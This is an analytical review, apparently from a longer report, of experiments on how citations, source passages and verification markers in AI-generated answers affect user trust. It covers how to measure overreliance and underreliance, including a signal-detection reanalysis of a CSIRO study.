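The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. In the main analysis, citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27. Random citations therefore came out only about 0.13 points above none, a difference that a study of this size probably can't distinguish from zero. The paper directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the answers without citations, and this difference could also be due to chance.

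"Checked" here means that the participant moved the mouse over the citation number. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 42% of the people who saw citations did it at least once. Participants gave lower ratings to answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check when they already have doubts. The result fits that theory, but people may also have given lower ratings because the links disappointed them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to choose at random who checks.

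Checking an irrelevant link didn't seem to reduce people's trust in the tool. After participants checked a random citation, their ratings of the next few answers did not clearly fall. Perhaps they didn't notice that the citation was irrelevant, since it is often hard to tell from a web address what is on the page.

### One bad link among several

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in March and April 2024 after the researchers had published their plan for it. The 4,927 participants matched the US adult population in gender and ethnicity and, less closely, in age. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw them with their links and another without. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers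 averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

Links raised the score by 0.09 points. The main analysis makes this result look more certain than it is, because it treats each person's nine ratings as independent. The researchers also ran a test that randomly reassigned people to groups in the data 500 times, and chance alone produced a difference this large about 3% of the time. The effect is probably real, but it could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Ding and colleagues also treat each person's ratings as independent, and they didn't run a reassignment test.

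For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral also made a version in which they replaced one link with a bad one. The bad link was broken in five of these versions and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the links group saw some answers with a bad link and some without. The bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.01.

Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", but their experiment supports a narrower claim. It replaced one link in each answer, so it didn't test answers in which every link was bad. Only two answers had an irrelevant link, and the interval for those is wider than the whole effect of adding links. The result for broken links is firmer, but readers have to click a link to find out that it's broken. Participants who were shown links made only about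 one extra click for every three answers, so most probably never found out.

The remaining two answers were already faulty in Google's own version. The answer about how governments fight inflation recommended more spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of only three subjects on which links clearly raised trust, so readers trusted a wrong answer more because of a link that would have exposed the mistake if they had opened it.

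### Labels on a screenshot

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults in June 2025 and found even smaller effects. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it was followed by source icons alone, source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, a confidence rating in words or as a percentage, or nothing.

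No two of these versions differed clearly in perceived accuracy. Source icons produced somewhat more trust than percentages, but Warren and colleagues report that the labels often made no difference compared with no label.

Participants were also poor at spotting errors. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.63, even though one wrong answer said to water a snake plant every day and another gave five times the correct starting dose. Labeling an answer as high confidence rather than low confidence raised its rating by 0.15 points, the same as the gap between right and wrong answers, although the researchers had assigned the labels regardless of whether the answer was right.

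When participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer made a difference, and trust in wrong answers fell sharply. This is as one would expect, since they no longer needed the label to judge whether the answer was right.

These participants couldn't open the sources, judged a single example, and had no decision to make afterwards. So the experiment measures first impressions of a label. It doesn't test what happens when people can read the evidence on the same screen.

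### Why the effects differ in size

The three experiments used different scales, so the table shows each result as a share of its scale and in standard deviations. These conversions are rough calculations from the published figures.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in trust | Share of the scale's range | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | One or five citations, or none | +0.40 (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.5% | 0.17 |
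| Li and Aral | Links or no links | +0.09 (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.5% | 0.08 |
| Warren and colleagues | Source icons or no label | No clear difference | – | – |

All of these effects are small, and the experiments disagree less than their summaries suggest. Warren and colleagues had the largest sample, but they divided it among many versions, which left only about 520 people with source icons alone and about as many with no label. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 standard deviations or more. They could just about have detected an effect as large as Ding and colleagues found, but would probably have missed one as small as Li and Aral found.

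The subject of the question may explain some of the remaining difference. Łajewska and Balog (2026) found in *Trust Me on This* that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, participants largely ignored the sources. Five of Li and Aral's nine questions were about policy debates on which many Americans already have a view. Ding and colleagues' participants asked whatever they liked, and got answers so short that a citation was one of the few things they could judge by.

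People may also have grown used to citations between early 2024 and mid-2025, as more chatbots began to display them. Nobody has tested this by repeating one of the earlier experiments.

### Is the added trust deserved?

Aral and colleagues point out that links raise trust in AI answers even when the links are bad, that AI search cites more low-credibility sources than ordinary search does, and that people click on links less often when they see an AI summary. They argue that this combination could lead to many more errors of judgement as AI search spreads.

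There is also evidence that readers can't tell from an answer whether its sources are good. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a national referendum. Experts checked a set of its web-search answers and objected to at least one source in over a third of them, nearly always because the source was untrustworthy or irrelevant. Answers that used these sources could still be fluent and on topic.

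It can be reasonable to trust cited answers more, even without opening the sources. If a tool cites sources mainly when it has searched for them, and searching makes its answers more accurate, then its cited answers are more likely to be right. Shoppers reason similarly when they prefer a shop that offers refunds, though most of them never return anything. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

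The experiments can't refute this defence, because the researchers deliberately made citations unrelated to quality. Li and Aral kept the text of each answer the same with and without links, and Ding and colleagues added links to answers that GPT-4 had already written. Participants in both studies may have been following a rule that works well enough outside the experiments.

The defence also justifies some of readers' indifference to bad links. In Oumi's audit of AI Overviews, 91% of the answers were correct but only 39% were both correct and fully supported, so at least 85% of the answers without full support were still correct. Readers who only wanted an answer would have gained little by noticing the faulty citations, though readers who needed evidence for it would have gained a lot.

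A shop's refund offer is a useful sign of quality because it costs a bad shop more than a good one, but a citation takes almost no effort to add. If readers respond to the presence of links and not to their quality, a developer can win trust by attaching links to whatever the model has written. As more developers do this, a citation becomes a weaker sign that an answer is reliable. So trust in cited answers could be reasonable on average today and still be easy to exploit.

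To settle this, researchers would need to measure accuracy and trust on the same answers and in the same unit. They could ask a tool real users' questions twice, once with search and citations and once without, and have experts grade the answers. They would then show the cited answers to readers, removing the citations for a random half of the readers, and ask how likely each answer is to be right.

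Suppose the cited answers are right 90% of the time and the uncited ones 84%. If citations raise readers' estimates of the answers' accuracy by about 6 percentage points, the added trust is deserved, but if they raise them by 15, most of it isn't. Detecting the 6-point gap in accuracy would take about 490 answers of each kind. The researchers should also compare readers' estimates with the 90%, because readers who had underestimated the tool's accuracy could end up with better estimates even if the citations raised them by more than 6 points.

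They would also have to separate cited answers whose sources support them from those whose sources don't. Average trust can seem appropriate even when readers trust both kinds equally. If the answers with bad citations are wrong more often, some of readers' trust in them is unearned.

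## Laying out the evidence for the reader

Few readers follow ordinary links to sources, perhaps partly because they have to load another page, find the relevant passage and keep the claim in mind while they read. A better layout reduces the effort of checking, which is *c* in the earlier rule, *p* × *L* > *c*.

### A link, or the passage on the same screen

A link to the source is easy to build and takes the reader to the full context, including who published the page. Showing the relevant passage beside the answer saves the reader from searching the page for it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people read evidence that is one click away on the same screen.

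The study's 208 paid online participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI labelled each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and was wrong half the time. Two evidence documents were in closed boxes in the same window. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". Two-thirds also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's certainty.

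Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened a document. Participants who got a written explanation read less of the evidence. Between 55% and 57% of them opened everything, compared with 83% of those who got no explanation.

Participants followed the AI's advice 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The explanations made no clear difference to these figures. Participants therefore declined 64% of the wrong verdicts (the error detection rate), but also 27% of the correct ones. Declining correct verdicts was a mild form of underreliance, since it only meant asking for more research.

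The experiment doesn't show that the evidence improved anyone's decisions, because every participant had access to it. It also doesn't show that the layout alone led participants to read so much, because they were doing a paid fact-checking task with little else on the screen. In early trials, participants read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI.

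The researchers also withheld the names of the sources and told participants to treat them all as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess the source from the writing style, and some took statistics as a sign of credibility. A tool that shows a passage outside its original page should therefore put the publisher and date beside it.

An ordinary link to a website may not show what an AI agent saw there. Suppose the agent looks for the cheapest student flat in Detroit by choosing a location, applying a student filter and sorting by price. The link may open the site with none of these settings. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a viewer that reopens each page as the agent left it and highlights the relevant parts. In one case, a reader could see that the agent had searched Highland Park instead of Detroit and could correct the location on the spot.

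Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using the viewer for four and ordinary source links for the other four. Tasks completed correctly took an average of 130 seconds with the viewer and 168 with links. People got 46 of 56 tasks right with the viewer and 42 of 56 with links, a gap that chance could easily explain.

Much of the saving probably came from showing fewer pages. In 96 recorded tasks, only 42% of the pages that agents visited mattered to the answer. But the model that selects pages for the viewer missed about 14% of the pages that mattered, so readers also need a way to open the full list.

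### The whole source or an extract

A whole source shows the reader a passage's context, but finding one figure in a long report takes time. An extract is quicker to read but may omit a sentence that changes its meaning, such as the council's remark about the town-wide fall in injuries. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that extracts were a good compromise for simple checks, though the full document may work better for complex ones.

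*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that long extracts add irrelevant reading, while short ones may leave out who or what a sentence is about. The length of the extract also affects how well a model cites. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four open models cite the blocks as they wrote. They compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text.

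Citation quality, a score that combines precision and recall, was usually best with blocks of four to eight sentences. Depending on the model and the amount of text cited, the best block size scored 2% to 97% higher than the smallest, with a median of 40%. Answer correctness barely changed. In one example, a sentence named Alberic III, and the sentences after it gave the relationship the question was about. With single-sentence blocks, the model cited only the sentence with the name.

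Part of the advantage may come from the scoring, which favours longer blocks because it counts a block as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant. But recall doesn't have this bias, and it also peaked at eight sentences for the two largest models.

Single-sentence citations may not save the reader time. Wang and colleagues found that, for statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, models limited to single sentences cited about nine scattered ones, of which only 30% to 39% were relevant. They didn't time any readers, but when they judged 200 statements themselves, they often had to read beyond extracts of one or two sentences, and they had trouble finding the relevant part in extracts of 16 or more.

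A reasonable compromise is to show a paragraph of four to eight sentences, highlight the words that matter, and link to that passage in the full source. In the council report, a paragraph of that length would probably include the sentence about the rest of the town.

### One citation per paragraph or per claim

One citation at the end of a paragraph keeps the text readable and suits a conclusion that rests on several sentences, but the reader can't tell which claims it covers. If a paragraph says that injuries fell, that boundary roads were unaffected and that residents approve, a single "[A]" at the end may support only the first claim. Citing each claim separately would show that the other two have no source. Traceable Texts, an interface described in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026), links individual phrases in a summary to the matching phrases in the source.

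*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a very detailed version of this idea. The software splits both the answer and the source papers into claims and matches them. When a reader clicks a claim in the answer, a side panel shows the matching claim from a paper, with its evidence. If the answer left out relevant claims from the papers, red cards list them, and a bar shows the share of relevant claims it included. Citations can't show these omissions, because they can only be attached to sentences that are in the answer.

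Twenty-six NASA researchers edited two AI-written drafts about papers on Mars exploration. They edited one with PaperTrail and the other with a plainer interface that showed the source text behind a sentence. With PaperTrail, their trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they changed no more of the draft. The similarity between the draft and the edited version was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means no edits.

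Usability ratings also fell, from 5.05 to 4.48. One participant called the interface "cluttered" on a small laptop, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had kept them from using the evidence, so the ratings may understate the problem.

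The similarity score doesn't measure whether participants made good use of what they learned. Deleting one false claim from a 300-word draft hardly changes the score, and a participant who finds a draft sound should leave it unchanged. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure whether the edits made the drafts more accurate. They suggest showing a simple cue first, such as the coverage bar, and letting readers open the individual claims if they want.

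### What to show first

A busy reader may miss a claim that needs checking if it appears late in a long answer. To prevent this, a tool can list the most doubtful claims first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a list with a label on every sentence.

Eighteen regular users of AI each reviewed two long answers for an imaginary teammate and could check five items in each. In one answer, every sentence was labeled as having low, medium or high support. In the other, U-Lens ranked specific doubtful spots, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. Both versions used signals recorded while the model was writing.

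| | Label on every sentence | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without errors | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The figures also imply that good marking doesn't guarantee good judgement. Nearly all the items people checked with U-Lens contained errors, so people must have misjudged about a quarter of those errors.

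The list would probably prevent fewer wasted checks if a better model wrote the answers, because most flags are false when errors are rare, as the earlier formula shows. A small model wrote these answers, and the researchers left out nearly flawless ones. U-Lens also added explanations and marked smaller pieces of text, so the ranking may not account for all of the benefit.

The list also discouraged some people from reading the rest. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues recommend telling readers what the system has and hasn't checked, and letting them switch between the list and the full answer.

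U-Lens ranks claims by doubt alone, but the consequences of an error matter too. Suppose one claim has a 30% chance of being wrong and would waste 20 minutes if it were, while another has a 5% chance and would waste ten hours. The expected losses are 6 and 30 minutes, so if both checks take equally long, the reader should check the less doubtful claim first.

### How to mark doubtful claims

Readers can take in colours quickly but may think the software has checked more than it has. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 creative professionals develop climate stories with an AI that quoted from research documents. One version of the tool had only numbered citations. The other also underlined each quotation in green if it matched the source, yellow if it partly matched and red if it hardly matched. Clicking an underlined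 quotation opened the source at that passage.

The warnings were accurate. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 were yellow or red, and 79 of those were wrong. Participants also hovered more often over each low-confidence quotation than over each green one, so the colours drew attention to the quotations that most needed checking.

It is less clear whether people checked more. Hovers rose from 3.5 per person in the plain version to 21.4 in the coloured one, but 95% of the hovers in the coloured version were on the coloured underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Participants opened an average of 2.6 sources with the colours and 1.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant described the quotations as "a big wall of text".

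Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11, whereas PaperTrail had lowered it on the same questionnaire. A likely reason is that PaperTrail showed readers what was missing or unsupported, while about 94% of the quotations in this experiment were marked green, which meant only that the words appeared in the source.

A short note can explain a problem with a claim better than a colour can. In the low-traffic answer, the tool could mark "The zone caused the fall" with the note "the report gives injury counts but no cause". It should use different notes for claims that the source contradicts, claims that the source doesn't mention, and claims that the tool hasn't checked. Supported claims can stay unmarked, as long as a line at the top shows how many claims the tool checked.

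A mark can also prompt the reader to check the text. InkSync, another design covered in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, highlights text that seems to add new information and asks the user to verify it, for example with a web search. According to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), earlier tests often found that warnings and similar designs helped people detect errors better or check faster, but researchers know little about how everyday users check AI output.

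### Why longer answers are harder to check

A good layout can't make up for an answer with far more claims than anyone will check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how likely a partial check is to miss every error.

Suppose an answer has *n* claims, two of them false, and a reader checks *b* claims at random. The chance that the reader doesn't check the first false claim is (*n* − *b*) / *n*. In that case, *n* − *b* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 claims also go unchecked, and the second false claim may be one of them. So

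chance of missing both = (*n* − *b*) / *n* × (*n* − *b* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

With five checks, the chance is 22% (5/10 × 4/9) for an answer with 10 claims and 76% (35/40 × 34/39) for an answer with 40.

Finding no errors in a longer answer is weaker evidence that it has none. Suppose half of all answers contain two false claims and the other half contain none. If a reader has a chance *m* of missing both false claims, then an answer in which the reader finds no errors has a 1 / (1 + *m*) chance of being free of them, which falls as *m* rises.

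| Claims in the answer | Chance that five checks miss both errors | Chance of no errors if five checks find none | Checks needed to raise that chance to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

Before any check, the chance of no errors was 50%, so a reader who checks five claims in an 80-claim answer and finds no errors has learned almost nothing about the answer as a whole. To raise that chance to 80%, the reader has to check half of the claims at every length in the table.

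Longer answers usually contain more errors. If a fifth of the claims are false at any length, a reader who checks five at random will find no errors 22% of the time in a 10-claim answer and 32% of the time in an 80-claim answer. The 80-claim answer has 16 false claims, and on average 15 of them remain unchecked.

Bańka and Chudziak assume that readers choose claims at random and judge each one correctly. Marking the doubtful claims lets readers choose much better. Suppose a verifier flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, as in the earlier invented example. In the 40-claim answer with two errors, it flags about five claims on average. A reader who checks every flagged claim misses both errors only if the verifier missed both. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, compared with 76% for five random checks. If the reader also misjudges a quarter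 of the false claims they check, as people did with U-Lens, the chance of missing both errors rises to 16%.

In a 10-claim answer with two errors, the verifier flags only two or three claims, so the reader gets the same protection for about half the work. Builders should therefore put fewer claims in each answer and mark the doubtful ones for checking first. They should cut details that the reader didn't ask for, but keep warnings such as "the report gives no cause". A tool can also put further detail behind a short answer, so that readers open and check only the parts they plan to use.

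## How to measure whether a tool improves judgement

After shortening the answers and marking the doubtful claims, a builder still has to find out whether readers judge answers better. Satisfaction, trust, speed and average accuracy are easy to measure, but each can improve while readers accept more wrong answers.

### What the usual measures miss

Satisfaction and trust ratings record how people feel about a tool, and people may like it for reasons unrelated to its reliability. Łajewska and Balog found that readers' trust in an answer depended on its clarity and what they already knew, as well as its quality. Even accurate trust isn't enough, because a reader who correctly believes that a tool is right nine times out of ten may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

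A tool that speeds up checking is an improvement only if people still catch as many errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

Average accuracy, the share of answers that people judge correctly, depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, someone who accepts them all without reading scores 90%. Someone who catches 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects 12 right answers scores 86%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends finding out in advance what score a person could get by handing in the AI's output. When the task is to check answers, that score is the share of answers that are right.

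An average can also hide where an improvement came from. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI help raised people's accuracy by about 10 points on average. The gain was 17.4 points on 46 questions that the AI had got right, but only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on 76 questions that it had got wrong.

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

A tester should calculate two rates:

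overreliance = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

underreliance = right answers rejected / right answers shown

If people must accept or reject every answer, the error detection rate is 1 minus overreliance. If they can also choose "not sure", the tester should count those responses separately. With *p* as the share of answers that are wrong,

average accuracy = *p* × error detection rate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − underreliance).

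Studies don't all calculate overreliance as a share of the same total. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a rate of 1.7% of the cases in which people were right to begin with. That rate can't be compared with a share of wrong answers.

Many experiments also ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this two-step design in 20. It lets researchers calculate how often people who start out wrong switch to a correct AI answer, and how often people keep a correct answer when the AI's is wrong. But if the person and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. People who use a cited answer seldom write their own first, so a one-step test, which shows the AI's answer immediately, is closer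 to ordinary use.

### Designing the test

A sound test has five steps:

1. Collect the tool's answers to real users' questions, and have experts mark each one right or wrong. If there are too few errors, write more that match the real ones in length, detail and tone.
2. Assign people at random to the new version or to a comparison group that gets the same answers with the plain source.
3. Have each person accept or reject every answer, and record the time for all judgements, including mistaken ones.
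4. Report overreliance and underreliance separately, with intervals.
5. Recruit people who would really use the tool, and give their mistakes consequences like those at work.

The comparison group matters because a new feature may be better than no help but worse than a link to the document.

Few studies meet the last condition. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out that lay participants in a simulated medical task may not have weighed false positives and false negatives differently, whereas doctors would. Tests should also require a realistic amount of effort. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in an experiment with 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. If rejecting an answer at work means writing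 a new one, a test that lets people reject answers with one click will overstate how often they do so at work.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark that was three points too low or too high. When the mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair one if the mark they saw was labelled as an AI's rather than a human colleague's. When it was too high, the label made no clear difference, so a test should include errors in both directions. Every mark the teachers were shown was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often they would have changed a correct one.

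*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. A better scheme pays people for each error they catch and deducts pay for each right answer they reject, in proportion to the harm that missing an error or rejecting a right answer does in practice.

The test also has to include enough wrong answers. If a tool raises the share of errors people catch from 74% to 84%, the test needs about 260 independent judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Each group must therefore judge about 870 answers in total if 30% are wrong, or 5,200 if 5% are. To keep tests smaller, testers tend to include a higher proportion of wrong answers than the real tool produces, which can change the result.

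### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran a test with most of these features and published it in March 2026 as *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They recruited 162 people in the United States through an online platform, and each person judged 15 AI answers, five about each of three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered where the reported study took place, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

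The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers prompted for "plausible but incorrect" ones and edited them to match the correct ones in form and detail. One article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. On average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

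Each group of 54 people had a different aid. One had the full article as a PDF, one had the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for the answer, and one had an AI-written explanation but not the article.

| | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
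| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the aid (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The differences in accuracy and confidence were not statistically significant. A product team that saw only these averages might well choose the AI explanations, which had the highest ratings and cut the time per answer by 45%. The one sign of a problem is that people accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right.

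### What the averages hide

The published averages are enough to estimate how people did on right and wrong answers separately. With 30% of answers wrong,

accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − underreliance) + 0.3 × (1 − overreliance)

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − underreliance) + 0.3 × overreliance.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes underreliance and gives

overreliance = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6.

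For the AI explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.6. The table shows the derived figures for all three groups.

| | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Wrong answers rejected (error detection) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Irons and colleagues show error detection only in a bar chart, but they also report statistical tests of the differences between groups. The explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-document group and 1.78 below the passage group. The derived gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points are consistent with those results if individual scores had a standard deviation of 23 to 28 points. That is plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong answers, so chance alone would give a spread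 of about 20 points. The seven-point gap between the passage and full-document groups could easily be due to chance.

Over 100 answers, people with AI explanations would save about 34 minutes compared with people who had the full document. They would also accept about ten more wrong answers and reject about five fewer right ones. Average accuracy would fall by only about five points, because the second change offsets about half of the first.

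Irons and colleagues also compared the share of answers people accepted with the share that were right, which was 70%. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists this comparison among several ways to define excessive reliance. Another is whether people accept a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. The explanation group accepted 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so it relied too much by the first definition but not by the second. Accepting 70% of answers is little evidence of good judgement, since a person who did so at random would catch only 30% of the errors.

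Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, helps explain the difference between the groups. It separates a person's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before rejecting one (the threshold):

sensitivity = *z*(error detection rate) − *z*(underreliance)

threshold = −½ × (*z*(error detection rate) + *z*(underreliance))

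Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. From the derived rates, sensitivity was about 2.0 with the full document, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with AI explanations. The thresholds, in the same order, were 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15. The explanations seem to have made people much more reluctant to reject answers, with little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These estimates are rough. Sensitivity in the explanation group would be 1.6 if 28% of the answers had been wrong and 2.3 if 32% had been, though error detection would change by only about a percentage point.

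Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how much evidence 290 people solving word puzzles wanted before saying that a theme was present. AI recommendations lowered this threshold, but overall accuracy did not clearly differ from that of people without AI.

The CSIRO result applies to one-sided explanations presented as independent checks. The researchers told the AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The AI sometimes ignored its instructions and said that an answer was wrong. An AI that really checked the answers might have led to fewer mistakes.

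The researchers also excluded articles for which people had barely opened their aid, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The results therefore describe people who look at the evidence, which few readers do in ordinary use. The times cover only correct judgements, not answers people misjudged. The aids made no clear difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as a study's location, but on lists and summaries, people with AI explanations were less accurate than people with the full document.

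### How the ranking depends on the error rate

The table shows what people's average accuracy would be if their overreliance and underreliance stayed the same while the share of wrong answers changed. It also shows the accuracy of someone who accepts every answer.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 84% | 95% | 95% |
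| 10% | 89% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| 18% | 88% | 84% | 88% | 82% |
| 30% | 86% | 83% | 81% | 70% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% | 69% | 50% |

AI explanations lose 33 points of error detection compared with the full document but avoid 7 points of underreliance. They therefore have the higher average accuracy when

*p* × 0.33 < (1 − *p*) × 0.07,

which is true when fewer than about 18% of answers are wrong. They would still let through 60% of the errors. Below about 11%, even someone who accepts everything scores higher than the full-document group. A team that tested a fairly good model and looked only at average accuracy could conclude that showing people the source makes them worse at judging answers.

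### What each mistake costs

Accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. In practice, a false alarm may cost a few minutes of rechecking, while a missed error may spoil a report. Let *L* be the loss from accepting a wrong answer, as in the earlier rule for when a check pays, and *f* the cost of rejecting a right one. Then

average cost of mistakes = *p* × overreliance × *L* + (1 − *p*) × underreliance × *f*.

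When 5% of answers are wrong, mistakes do less total harm with the full document than with AI explanations if *L* is more than about four times *f*. When 2% are wrong, *L* has to be more than about eleven times *f*.

The time spent checking also counts. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, a missed error wastes 60 minutes and a false alarm wastes 6. The table gives the expected minutes lost per 100 answers.

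| | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 79 | 58 | 179 | 300 |
| False alarms | 52 | 90 | 11 | 0 |
| Checking time | 76 | 55 | 42 | 0 |
| **Total** | **207** | **203** | **232** | **300** |

At this error rate, AI explanations led to much higher accuracy than the passages, but they now took more time overall. If a missed error wasted only 20 minutes, accepting everything would take the least time, at 100 minutes, followed by AI explanations at 113. A builder therefore has to estimate *L* and *f* before choosing a design.

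*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also argues for scoring decisions by what they earn or lose. On its scale, 0 is the result of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, and 1 is the result of choosing between their answers as well as the available information allows. If the person alone would earn 75 points, the AI alone 80 and the best possible choice between their answers 90, then a person who earns 84 with the AI's help scores 0.4, or 40% of the possible gain.

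Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. These need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct how often they follow it, but won't show them which answers are wrong. The method suits two-step tests because it requires knowing what people would have answered alone.

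### Why behaviour may change when errors are rare

The calculations above assume that people would catch the same share of errors whether 30% or 5% of answers were wrong. They probably wouldn't, and some change would be reasonable. To keep the cost of mistakes as low as possible, a person should reject an answer when the evidence against it is at least

(1 − *p*) / *p* × *f* / *L*

times as probable if the answer is wrong as if it is right. If both mistakes cost the same, this ratio is 2.3 when 30% of answers are wrong and 19 when 5% are, so people should become much more reluctant to reject. But if a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the ratio at 5% is only 1.9.

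Research on visual search suggests that people become more reluctant to report targets when they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, on tasks such as finding weapons in luggage scans. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were about 1.8 standard deviations higher than when about half the trials had a target, while their sensitivity did not clearly change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller.

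If readers of AI answers behave similarly, a test with many errors will overstate how well people catch errors in ordinary use. If the full-document group kept its sensitivity but became as reluctant to reject answers as the explanation group, its error detection would fall from 74% to about 43%.

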